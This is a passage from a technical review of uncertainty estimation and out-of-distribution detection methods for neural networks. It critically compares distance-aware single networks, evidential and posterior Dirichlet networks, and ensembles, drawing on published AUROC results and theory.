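Mukhoti and colleagues tested the separation by adding ambiguous digits with several plausible labels to MNIST and using pictures of clothing as OOD data. The entropy of the softmax output could not separate the two, because it was high for ambiguous digits but took almost any value for clothing. The feature density of a residual network with spectral normalization did separate them. With LeNet and VGG-16, two older architectures without residual connections, the densities of digits and clothing overlapped,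 as expected after feature collapse. That comparison changes both the architecture and the normalization, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

On CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs, the AUROC figures were:

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| DUQ | 93.7% | 85.9% | 86.8% |
| SNGP | 94.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| DDU | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
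| Ensemble of five ordinary networks | 97.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% |

DDU was the best single network on all three and roughly matched the ensemble. DUQ did worse than the ordinary network everywhere. DDU's margin over SNGP on CIFAR-100 is tiny, so its main advantage on near-OOD images is simplicity. The main comparison also omits the obvious control of fitting the same density to a network without spectral normalization.

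### Unfamiliar inputs and mistaken predictions

All these tests measure whether a method can recognise inputs from another dataset. Postels and colleagues tested whether its uncertainty also rises when the network is wrong. They trained networks on clean images and evaluated them on corrupted images from the same classes. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one.

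The experiments used CIFAR images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They also included networks trained to label every pixel of a street scene. These networks were tested on corrupted Cityscapes photographs and on scenes from the CARLA driving simulator, with the sun gradually lowered and the rain increased. Another baseline, Monte Carlo dropout, keeps dropout on at test time and averages many predictions.

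| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 78.2% | 76.2% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.6% | 81.8% | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| Deep ensemble | 85.0% | 82.4% | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| SNGP | 83.3% | 78.8% | 83.3% | 85.3% |
| DUQ | 77.3% | did not converge | did not converge | not tested |
| DDU | 67.3% | 63.5% | 73.1% | 46.7% |

SNGP did better than the ordinary network in three of the four tests and slightly worse on CARLA, though Postels and colleagues write that it was consistently better. DDU did worse than the ordinary network in all four, and worse than chance on CARLA.

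They attribute DDU's failure to its density, which doesn't account for how close an input is to a class boundary. The density reflects everything in the features, including much that has no bearing on whether the prediction is right. A road at dusk, for example, may have very unusual features even though the network labels it correctly. SNGP's uncertainty comes from the prediction itself, so it also depends on how close the input is to a class boundary.

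The test is somewhat unfair to DDU, because Mukhoti and colleagues never meant the density to predict mistakes on its own. A system could combine it with the softmax entropy, but the designer would then have to decide how to weigh the two. A driving system that hands over control whenever the density is low would do so every evening. When the task is to detect a new kind of object, the density doesn't need to predict mistakes, because any class the network chooses is wrong.

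### What spectral normalization contributes

The argument for these methods depends on the network preserving distances between inputs, so removing spectral normalization should make its uncertainty estimates worse. When Liu and colleagues removed it from a 12-layer SNGP network on the two-dimensional two-moons data, the estimates did get worse, and uncertainty again depended mostly on distance from the class boundary.

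In the 2022 results, removing spectral normalization made almost no difference on CIFAR. The Gaussian process alone scored within half a point of SNGP on three of the four CIFAR tests. On the fourth, CIFAR-100 against house numbers, SNGP was 1.1 points ahead, but results varied by about two points between runs. Spectral normalization on its own did not improve an ordinary network, although the 2020 paper had reported clear gains from it on the same datasets, with the other score and metric. Adding it to the Gaussian process did help on other data, by 2.8 points on CLINC and 1.8 on the genomics data.

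Postels and colleagues trained small networks on digits with constraints of varying strength, rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees, and measured how well uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones. If these methods work because they preserve distance, a stronger constraint should give better uncertainty, at least up to a point. For DUQ, a stronger penalty went with worse uncertainty (correlation −0.83). The correlations for the two methods that use spectral normalization had opposite signs, 0.58 for SNGP and −0.30 for DDU. The networks had three hidden layers, and Postels and colleagues do not mention residual connections. If there were none, the test could provide little evidence about the lower bound.

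They suspect that the trouble comes from preserving pixel distance. Brightening all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image by 0.1 × √3072, or 5.5. Replacing a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, which is large enough to hold an animal's whole head, moves it by 5.2 if each of the patch's 300 values changes by 0.3. A network that preserved pixel distances would therefore treat a slightly brighter cat as no more familiar than a cat with another animal's head.

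The same arithmetic limits how well distance can identify near-OOD inputs. Two photographs of trucks with different backgrounds may be much farther apart in pixels than a truck and a bus on the same street. Even a perfect lower bound would only ensure that the bus and the truck have different features, not that the bus is farther from the trucks than they are from one another.

In *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, which extends SNGP, Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021) concede that distance between raw inputs may not be meaningful. They argue that the network still has some freedom to rearrange its features, and that training encourages this because meaningful distances improve its predictions. That is plausible, but the same freedom also allows features to collapse.

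Liu and colleagues offer a more formal defence by proving that bounds on surface distance imply bounds on distance in meaning, as long as the ratio between the two distances is finite. But the implied bounds weaken as the ratio grows. For example, adding "not" to a sentence barely changes its surface but reverses its meaning. If the change in meaning is 100 times as large as the change on the surface, the lower bound is 100 times weaker for the sentences where it matters.

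Data augmentation can teach a network more directly which differences to ignore. AugMix raised the score of the Gaussian process alone from 90.2% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and adding spectral normalization gave 92.5%. Liu and colleagues point out that augmentation requires expert knowledge of which changes are harmless. Such knowledge is hard to get for DNA sequences, and spectral normalization does not require it.

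### Later designs and pretrained models

Researchers have since tried to avoid the gradient penalty, the reliance on residual connections, or both. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces DUQ's feature extractor with a network that satisfies the bi-Lipschitz condition by construction, so it needs no penalty. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) compares an input's features with a set of learned prototypes and works with any architecture. It reports better OOD detection than earlier methods on images and text. A stated limitation is the lack of a deep theoretical understanding of why features collapse, and the paper leaves large vision tasks and large language models to future work.

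Large pretrained models also pose a practical difficulty. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) says that DUQ and DDU provide high-quality epistemic uncertainty from a single network without sampling, but that both require changes to the model. Spectral normalization has to act while the network learns its features. A large pretrained model has done most of that learning before it is fine-tuned for a particular task, and a new output layer cannot restore distinctions the model has already discarded.

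## Networks that predict how much evidence they have

DDU separates unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones by fitting a density to a trained classifier's features. Other designs train the network to make that distinction in its output. An ordinary classifier gives one set of class probabilities for each input, whereas these networks predict a distribution over possible sets. The less evidence the network has about the probabilities, the wider the distribution.

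### Counting evidence

The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ for each class. Its density for a set of class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ is proportional to

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}$$

The parameters behave like counts. If they all equal 1, every set of probabilities is equally likely. Each observation of class k adds 1 to $\alpha_k$. If S is the sum of the parameters, the average probability of class k is $\alpha_k/S$, and the distribution gets narrower as S grows. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) calls $\alpha_k - 1$ the evidence for class k and defines the uncertainty as $u = K/S$.

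| Parameters | S | Average probabilities | Standard deviation, first class | Uncertainty K/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 24 points | 100% |
| (10, 10, 10) | 30 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 8 points | 10% |
| (30, 1, 1) | 32 | 94%, 3%, 3% | 4 points | 9.4% |

The first row represents no evidence, which is the right output for a picture of a shirt when the classes are digits. The second represents 27 observations split evenly among the classes, which suits a scrawl that people read in three different ways. The third represents 29 observations of a single class. In a fourth case, one class leads but there is little evidence. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) calls this case "dominant and uncertain". An example is (2, 1, 1), which has an uncertainty of 75%.

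Softmax gives the first two rows the same probabilities. If $\alpha_k = e^{f_k}$, where $f_k$ is the logit, then $\alpha_k/S$ is the softmax probability. Adding log 10 to every logit turns (1, 1, 1) into (10, 10, 10) and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine S, and these designs need a different loss.

### Prior networks: a flat target for outliers

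Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, set a target distribution for each kind of input and minimised

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{Dir}(\hat\alpha)\,\Vert\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x)))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\,\Vert\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x)))\big]$$

For a training example, the target $\hat\alpha$ has a large sum (100 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for digits), nearly all of it on the correct class. For an outlier, the target is the flat Dirichlet. Like Outlier Exposure (OE), the method needs a collection of outliers. The CIFAR-10 network used CIFAR-100, and its AUROC figures were:

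| OOD data | Ordinary network, confidence | Monte Carlo dropout, entropy | Prior network, confidence | Prior network, differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 90.1% | 90.6% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| LSUN scenes | 89.8% | 90.9% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 87.5% | 89.2% | 94.3% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (source of the outliers) | 86.4% | 87.5% | 95.6% | 95.8% |

Differential entropy measures how spread out the Dirichlet itself is. The prior network did much better than the ordinary one, but its plain confidence scored within half a point of differential entropy in every comparison. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from training with outliers, and the extra information in the Dirichlet added very little.

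Malinin and Gales argue that this is because CIFAR-10 and MNIST contain few ambiguous images. They made handwritten digits ambiguous by adding heavy noise in both training and testing, and used characters from the Omniglot dataset as the OOD data. The entropy of an ordinary network's prediction then separated the digits from the characters with an AUROC of only 58.4%, down from 98.8%. The prior network's differential entropy still reached 99.8%, which is the best evidence that a Dirichlet output can be used to distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones.

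But another measure of spread, mutual information, scored 22.3% on the same network, much worse than chance. The direction of the KL divergence may explain this. If an ambiguous input belongs to either of two classes equally often, and the targets for the two labels are (990, 10) and (10, 990), the loss above is lowest at parameters of about (0.24, 0.24). Parameters below 1 concentrate the distribution at the extremes, where one class is nearly certain. Such a distribution has higher mutual information than the flat Dirichlet but lower differential entropy, so the two measures would rank noisy digits and outliers in opposite orders.

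Reversing the divergence moves the minimum to the average of the two targets, (500, 500), which correctly represents plenty of evidence for an even split. The survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021) lists the reversed form as the pair's 2019 revision.

### Evidential deep learning: a penalty on misleading evidence

Sensoy and colleagues wanted to avoid training on outliers. Their network replaces the softmax with a layer of ReLU units whose outputs serve as the evidence. For a training example with label y, written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the main loss is the expected squared error:

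$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(y_k - \hat p_k)^2 + \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}\right], \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}$$

The first part measures the error of the average prediction, and the second measures the spread around it. Another term penalises evidence for wrong classes. It resets the correct class's parameter to 1 and computes the KL divergence from the resulting Dirichlet to the flat one. The weight on this term rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, so the network can find useful patterns before the penalty takes full effect.

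For the output (30, 1, 1), the main loss is about 0.01 and the penalty is zero if the first class is correct. If the second class is correct, the main loss is 1.82 and the penalty is 4.24. The network can then lower the loss by shifting evidence to the correct class or by producing less evidence overall.

Sensoy and colleagues tested an evidential network trained on digits with images of letters, and another trained on five CIFAR-10 classes with images from the other five. On these unfamiliar images, the networks' predictions were closer to an even spread over the classes than those of dropout, an ensemble or several Bayesian networks. Their accuracy on the classes they were trained on was comparable with that of the other methods, at 99.3% for digits and 83% for the five CIFAR-10 classes. When the researchers rotated a handwritten 1, a softmax network confidently classified it as a 2 between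 60 and 100 degrees, whereas the evidential network became much more uncertain after about 50 degrees.

However, the main OOD results show only the distribution of entropy on unfamiliar images. They show that the network was uncertain about those images, but not how well its uncertainty separated them from familiar ones. When attacks altered pixels to change the predicted class, the network also had much lower confidence in its wrong answers than a dropout network had. An attacker could instead try to raise the evidence for an unfamiliar image, as in the attacks on OE networks, and nothing in the loss prevents that.

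The penalty also makes an ambiguous input look like one the network has little evidence about. If an input belongs to either of two classes equally often and the network can fit it perfectly, the loss at full penalty weight is lowest when both parameters are about 1.12, which gives an uncertainty of 89%. This result doesn't depend on the number of training examples, so the uncertainty would still be 89% after a million of them, whereas a count of the evidence would give very large, equal parameters. Sensoy and colleagues partly intended this, because they wanted evidence to shrink to zero for any example the network cannot classify correctly.

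Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, found a symptom of this in trained networks, where the total evidence depended on an input's class. On text tasks, the class could be identified from the total evidence about as accurately as from the network's own predictions. They attribute this pattern to the network misclassifying some classes more often than others. The pattern was weak or absent in prior networks, which learn when to give little evidence by training on outliers instead of from their mistakes.

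### Posterior networks: evidence from a density

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, object that prior networks need OOD data in training, that no collection can represent everything outside the training distribution, and that nothing controls the parameters on inputs unlike either set. Their design, PostNet, computes the parameters from an estimate of how common similar inputs were in training:

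1. An encoder network turns the input into a short feature vector z.
2. For each class c, a *normalizing flow* estimates the density $q(z|c)$. A flow starts with a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, and reshapes it through reversible steps.
3. The evidence for class c is its number of training examples times this density: $\alpha_c = 1 + N_c\, q(z|c)$.

If a class has 5,000 examples and the density at z is 0.02, the evidence is 100. Far from the training features, the density approaches zero, so the Dirichlet becomes flat even though the network was trained without outliers. Each density must integrate to 1, so a high value in one region leaves less for the rest of the feature space. The encoder and flows are trained together to minimise the expected cross-entropy minus a small multiple of the Dirichlet's entropy, which favours wide distributions.

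The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with the VGG16 architecture. The OOD scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, with ID images as the positive class. In the last column, the house-number images have pixel values from 0 to 255, although the network expects values from 0 to 1.

| Method | Accuracy | House numbers | House numbers, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 82.8% | 53.6% | 53.7% |
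| Prior network | 27.5% | 43.2% | 19.1% |
| Prior network, reversed divergence | 64.8% | 49.4% | 24.8% |
| PostNet | 84.9% | 77.7% | 99.3% |

PostNet detected the unscaled images almost perfectly, while the prior networks failed badly on them. The ReLU theorem gives a reason to expect that failure on scaled-up inputs.

But this was a poor test of prior networks on ordinary images. The only outliers used in training were random noise, and an accuracy of 27.5% means that training had largely failed. The CIFAR-10 prior network that Malinin and Gales trained with CIFAR-100 as outliers had an error rate of only 8.5%. Charpentier and colleagues made a fairer comparison on MNIST, where they also trained a prior network with pictures of clothing as outliers. That network scored 100% on other pictures of clothing, compared with 97.2% for PostNet, but only 78.1% on Japanese characters, where PostNet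 scored 94.6%.

With all four encoders compared on CIFAR-10, PostNet's largest class probability was a better OOD score for house numbers than its total evidence. With a ResNet, for example, the class probability scored 79.9% and the total evidence 72.3%. The density also depends on the encoder's features, so feature collapse can still give an unfamiliar input plenty of evidence.

### What the labels leave open

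The more basic criticism is that labels cannot teach a network how much evidence it should have. Suppose 70% of inputs of a certain kind belong to the first of two classes, and compare three outputs that all have this average. A loss can score the average prediction, or it can score every possible prediction and average the results:

| Parameters | Loss of the average prediction | Average loss over the distribution |
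|---|---|---|
| (7, 3) | 0.6109 | 0.6640 |
| (70, 30) | 0.6109 | 0.6159 |
| (700, 300) | 0.6109 | 0.6114 |

Scoring only the average prediction does not determine how much evidence the network should report. Averaging the loss over the predicted distribution always favours more evidence, even if the training set contained only ten similar inputs. The best distribution is therefore a single point, with no uncertainty about the probability.

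In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) examined this problem for networks that learn distributions over probabilities by minimising a loss. A loss is *proper* if reporting the true distribution gives the lowest expected loss. Cross-entropy, for example, is proper for class probabilities. In 2023, the same three researchers extended this idea to networks that learn distributions over probabilities. According to *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024), the existing losses for such networks are not proper in this extended sense.

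Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, report an error in the 2022 proofs, which treat the differential entropy of a single point as zero when it is minus infinity. (A different Shen led the team that developed RecOE.) The criticism does not depend on those proofs, because Shen, Ryu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in another way, and Jürgens and colleagues proved a more general version of the result about single points.

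Since the labels don't determine the amount of evidence, the penalty does. Shen and colleagues show that the losses of prior networks with the reversed divergence, posterior networks and a related method all have the same form. With a penalty of weight λ, the ideal output for an ID input is

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,p(k|x)$$

where $p(k|x)$ is the true probability of class k. With ten classes and λ = 0.01, S is 110 and the uncertainty is 9.1%. With λ = 0.0001, S is 10,010 and the uncertainty is 0.1%. The size of the training set appears nowhere in the formula, although epistemic uncertainty should by definition shrink as data accumulate.

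Shen and colleagues confirmed this by training networks on datasets of increasing size. Accuracy on held-out images rose, but average epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty changed with the training setting λ, even though ambiguity in the data does not depend on λ. The formula assumes perfect training, and it describes the original evidential loss less exactly. The penalty in that loss ignores evidence for the correct class, so on an unambiguous example the loss keeps falling as evidence grows, and the final amount of evidence depends on when training stops.

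Jürgens and colleagues proposed a reference distribution to define how uncertain a network should be. It is the spread of predictions for a given input when many ordinary networks are each trained on a different training set of the same size. In their experiment, each input was a single number $x$, and the probability of one of the two classes was $0.5 + 0.4\sin 2\pi x$. The training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, and the tests also covered the range from 0.5 to 1, where there was no training data. They trained 100 ordinary networks to obtain the reference.

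Networks trained on the average loss without a penalty predicted distributions with almost no spread, as expected from the theory. Adding a penalty widened the distributions, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there was no training data. Changing the penalty's weight, λ, between 0.001 and 0.5 did not help much. When the loss scored only the average prediction, different runs on the same data produced very different amounts of evidence. Jürgens and colleagues call the penalty an "uncertainty budget" because λ fixes the total uncertainty over the training examples, whether or not that total is right.

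The reference used by Jürgens and colleagues depends on the architecture and training procedure, and it would have a narrow spread if the networks all made the same mistake on an unfamiliar input. They accept that it isn't the ground truth. Their theorem about penalties is fairly weak, since it proves only that for any data source some λ and some input give a mismatch. Their experiment provides stronger evidence, but only for a small problem with one input variable.

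### Good rankings from arbitrary numbers

These faults don't necessarily make the networks bad at OOD detection, because AUROC depends only on how the inputs rank by uncertainty. If every familiar input has an uncertainty of 0.1% and every unfamiliar one 0.2%, AUROC is 100%, even though both values correspond to a very large amount of evidence.

The losses do affect this order. When $\alpha_k = e^{f_k}$, the energy of an input is $-\log S$. Training pushes S towards a large value on ID inputs, and for prior networks it also pushes S towards K on outliers. Energy fine-tuning does nearly the same with its two margins. Shen and colleagues therefore interpret Dirichlet networks as energy-based OOD detectors whose scores have no clear statistical meaning.

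One of their experiments supports this interpretation. On CIFAR-10, they varied λ from 0.1 down to 0.0001, and smaller values always improved detection. The best detectors were therefore the networks with the least believable amounts of evidence. At λ = 0.0001, the ideal output corresponds to 10,000 observations for every image, twice the number of training images in its class.

Without outliers in training, no term in the loss lowers S on unfamiliar inputs, so the method depends on a side effect of training, perhaps the weaker features that Kang's and Dhamija's teams observed on unfamiliar images. Jürgens and colleagues suggest the scores may act as density estimates in feature space, but they consider this unproven.

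A good ranking is enough to flag the most unusual 5% of inputs for human review, but a developer cannot use it to determine whether more data would reduce the uncertainty, or whether an uncertainty of 10% is low enough to act on.

### Replies and repairs

*Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) describes the network as an analyst in *subjective logic*, a system that extends probability with an explicit "I don't know". Each Dirichlet corresponds to one opinion, which divides belief among the classes and leaves the rest as uncertainty. A proponent could therefore object that an opinion isn't meant to estimate how much retrained networks would vary, and shouldn't be judged by that standard. This is a reasonable answer to the comparison with the reference distribution, but not to the results on dataset size. Sensoy and colleagues define evidence as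 the amount of support collected from data, so it should change when the network is trained on a hundred times as much data.

PostNet's answer is more direct because its formula includes the number of training examples. Charpentier and colleagues call this number a certainty budget, which the network must distribute over the feature space. The budget constrains the network less than it seems to, because a density can be as high as necessary in a small enough region. An encoder that packs the training features tightly can therefore produce almost any amount of evidence for them, although the loss still favours the amount set by λ.

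Another fix is to derive the amount of evidence from a group of models. Shen and colleagues trained several networks on random subsets of the data, then trained a single Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This method was among the best at detecting OOD inputs and mistakes, especially on CIFAR-100, and its epistemic uncertainty fell as the dataset grew. Training the group takes extra computation, but only one network has to run afterwards.

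A single network trained to copy an ensemble does not always detect OOD inputs as well as an ensemble does. Charpentier and colleagues tested an earlier method of this kind on Sensorless Drive, a dataset with 49 numerical measurements per example, and held out two classes as OOD. The area under the precision-recall curve was 31.2% for the distilled network, 50.6% for an ensemble and 88.7% for PostNet.

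### Epistemic calibration

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, extends the idea of calibration to networks that output distributions over probabilities. For a task with two classes, take all the inputs that receive the same distribution Ψ, and let r be the share that belong to the first class. The network is *epistemically calibrated* if, for every Ψ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Psi}\left[(r-\phi)^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(\Psi)$$

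Here φ is a probability drawn from Ψ, so the reported variance must equal the average squared distance between such draws and the true frequency. This condition is stricter than ordinary calibration, which groups inputs only by their average prediction. Two groups could both have an average prediction of 70% but true frequencies of 60% and 80%, and their errors would cancel in an ordinary calibration test. The stricter test separates the groups if their reported variances differ.

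However, the left-hand side equals the variance plus the squared difference between r and the average of Ψ, so the condition holds whenever the average is right, no matter how wide the distribution is. If the true frequency is 70%, then (7, 3) and (700, 300) both pass. The evidential network that has 89% uncertainty about an even split it has seen a million times also passes. Checking epistemic calibration can reveal wrong averages that ordinary calibration misses, but not whether the amount of evidence is right.

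Hoarau tested methods on CIFAR-10 by turning it into ten yes/no tasks. Monte Carlo dropout and a variant that drops individual connections were among the best calibrated, and random forests were the worst of the methods whose uncertainty is meant to be a variance. The tests included no Dirichlet networks and used a fixed dataset, so they could not have shown the fault that Shen and colleagues found, which appears only when the amount of training data changes.

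## Groups of models that disagree on unfamiliar inputs

Jürgens and colleagues judged evidential networks against the spread of predictions from 100 separately trained networks. An ensemble runs several models on the same input, averages their class probabilities, and treats the spread, or disagreement, among their predictions as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

Averaging never gives a higher confidence than the members have on average, and it gives a lower one whenever they favour different classes. Here are three models that choose between cat, dog and truck:

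| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 98, 1, 1 | 98, 1, 1 | 98, 1, 1 | 98, 1, 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Familiar but ambiguous | 33, 33, 33 | 33, 33, 33 | 33, 33, 33 | 33, 33, 33 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar object | 98, 1, 1 | 1, 98, 1 | 1, 1, 98 | 33, 33, 33 | 1.10 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

The last three columns split the uncertainty of M models into two parts, using the entropy H:

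$$\underbrace{H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is how unsure the models are individually, and the epistemic part, I, is the uncertainty added by their disagreement. The second and third inputs have the same average prediction, so only the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty distinguishes them. But if all three models mistook the unfamiliar object for a cat, its row would be identical to the first.

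### Disagreement left to chance

The standard version is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced in 2017. Its members have the same architecture and training set, and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Each member minimises its own loss, which does not reward it for differing from the others, so whether they disagree on an unfamiliar input depends on these random differences.

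Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Agree to Disagree* that the members of an ensemble often learn much the same solution, because training favours the simplest feature that separates the classes. They trained pairs of networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then tested them on images of the form t × one + (1 − t) × zero, with t from −1 to 2. The plain ensembles were uncertain only near the boundary between the two classes, where small differences between the networks matter. An image far from the boundary is on the same side for both networks, so they agree on it.

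### Random functions that training cannot remove

One remedy is to build a difference into each member. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer gave every member a second network with random weights that never change. Member k outputs the sum

$$f_k(x) + p_k(x)$$

where $p_k$ is the fixed network, called the prior function, and training adjusts only $f_k$. Suppose the correct value for a training input is 2, and the prior functions of two members give 1.3 and −0.8. Their trainable parts then learn 0.7 and 2.8, and both sums are 2. For an input far from the training data, nothing teaches the trainable parts to cancel the prior functions, so the sums will usually differ. For linear models with Gaussian noise, this procedure (with noise also added to the training targets) produces exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution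 over models that the data and prior beliefs imply.

Osband and colleagues tested the idea on agents that learn by trial and error. In one task, an agent had to move right N times in a row to earn a reward of 1, with a small penalty for each move. Random exploration takes on the order of $2^N$ attempts. If no reward has been found yet, an ordinary ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, whereas with prior functions at least one member is likely to predict a reward in a place the agent has not visited. In tests with N up to 60, only the ensemble with prior functions handled the larger problems. Pulling each member's weights towards different random values, a simpler way to make them differ, had little or no benefit.

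These experiments show that disagreement is useful for exploration, but they did not test OOD detection. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) reports that prior functions were crucial for outperforming plain ensembles at predicting several labels jointly. Its prior functions were drawn from the same process that generated the data, which is not possible with real data.

Other methods push the members apart during training. Repulsive ensembles (D'Angelo and Fortuin, 2021) add a force to each training step that moves a member away from similar ones. If the force acts on weights, members can end up with very different weights but still compute the same function, for example because they have the same units in a different order. If it acts on outputs, the outputs must be compared on some set of inputs, and the members are supposed to agree on the training inputs. Anti-regularized ensembles (de Mathelin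 et al., 2023) reward large weights as long as the training loss stays low. Larger weights should amplify any differences between members on inputs far from the training data, though the loss does not directly require the members to differ.

### Rewarding disagreement on unlabelled data

A loss can ask for disagreement directly if it has inputs on which to measure it. D-BAT, the method of Pagliardini and colleagues, trains a first network as usual. It then trains a second one to classify the labelled data correctly while disagreeing with the first on a set of unlabelled inputs from elsewhere. With two classes, the extra loss on such an input is

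$$-\log\left(p_1 (1-q_1) + (1-p_1)\,q_1\right)$$

where $p_1$ and $q_1$ are the probabilities that the first and second networks give to class 1. If both are 0.9, the loss is 1.71. If the second network's probability drops to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.20.

The second network has to find another feature to disagree on these inputs while still classifying the training data. Pagliardini and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour and shape predicted the label equally well. A network trained the ordinary way relied on colour, and its accuracy was 12% on digits with random colours. When D-BAT trained two networks to disagree on those test images, without using their labels, the better one reached 90%.

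To test uncertainty, the D-BAT paper trained groups of four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes, used the other five as the unlabelled data for disagreement, and tested on CIFAR-100. The plain ensemble often gave more than 90% confidence, while most of D-BAT's predictions were below 70%. Accuracy was 92.0% for the plain ensemble and 91.2% for D-BAT. The paper reports histograms of confidence on OOD images but no AUROC, and only D-BAT had access to the extra five classes. The method can also fail in the same way as Outlier Exposure (OE). If a trivial cue separates the unlabelled inputs from the training data, the second network can disagree whenever it detects that cue and rely on the same feature as the first network for everything else.

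*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) presents a similar method, DivDis, which trains several predictors to be statistically independent of one another on unlabelled data from the setting where they will be used. It then needs a few labels to choose between them. DivDis uses the disagreement to find one predictor that works under the new conditions, not to measure uncertainty.

Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, designed their method, ERD, for detecting new classes. They imagine a hospital that collects a week of unlabelled X-rays, some of which may show a new disease:

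1. Take a classifier already trained on the known classes and make several copies.
2. For each copy, pick a different known class and give that label to every image in the unlabelled batch.
3. Fine-tune each copy on the labelled data together with its own falsely labelled batch.
4. Stop when accuracy on held-out familiar images is highest.
5. Flag an image if the copies' predictions differ by more than a chosen threshold, averaged over all pairs.

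Training must stop early, before the networks learn the false labels on familiar images. A network learns such a label late because it conflicts with the labels of many similar, correctly labelled images. Images of the new disease have no such conflict, so each copy of the network soon learns a different label for them. Țifrea and colleagues prove that a good stopping point exists for a two-layer network on neatly clustered data.

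The table gives AUROC for ERD, a plain ensemble, OE, and a binary classifier trained to separate the labelled set from the unlabelled batch. In each row, half of the dataset's classes were known and the other half were new.

| Dataset | Plain ensemble | OE | Binary classifier | ERD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 92% | 85% | 81% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 82% | 85% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78% | 74% | 66% | 81% |

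The binary classifier is the most informative comparison because it used the same unlabelled images and also stopped early. ERD beat it by 4 to 15 points, so the gain does not come from the extra data alone. The plain ensemble and OE were at a disadvantage, since half of ERD's unlabelled batch came from the classes it had to detect. On a set of medical imaging tasks, ERD reached an average AUROC of 91%, compared with 85% for the best earlier method. ERD suits a weekly review better than an immediate decision, and it needs at least a few examples of the new class in the batch.

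### A Bayesian last layer

Training and running several networks takes a lot of compute. Using one network and treating only its last layer as uncertain takes less. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) replaced the trained last-layer weights μ with a Gaussian distribution centred on μ. Any number of last layers can be sampled from this distribution, all using the same features. They obtained its covariance Σ from a *Laplace approximation*, which measures how sharply the training loss (including a penalty on large weights) rises as the weights move away from μ. The variance is large in directions where the loss hardly rises.

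For two classes and features φ, the logit becomes approximately

$$z = \frac{\mu^{\top}\phi}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}}$$

This is the same correction that SNGP uses, but here the variance has no maximum. If all the features grow tenfold, the numerator grows tenfold and, once the features are large, so does the denominator. The logit therefore levels off, and Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence far from the data is at most

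$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}, \qquad a = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi v_{\min}/8}}$$

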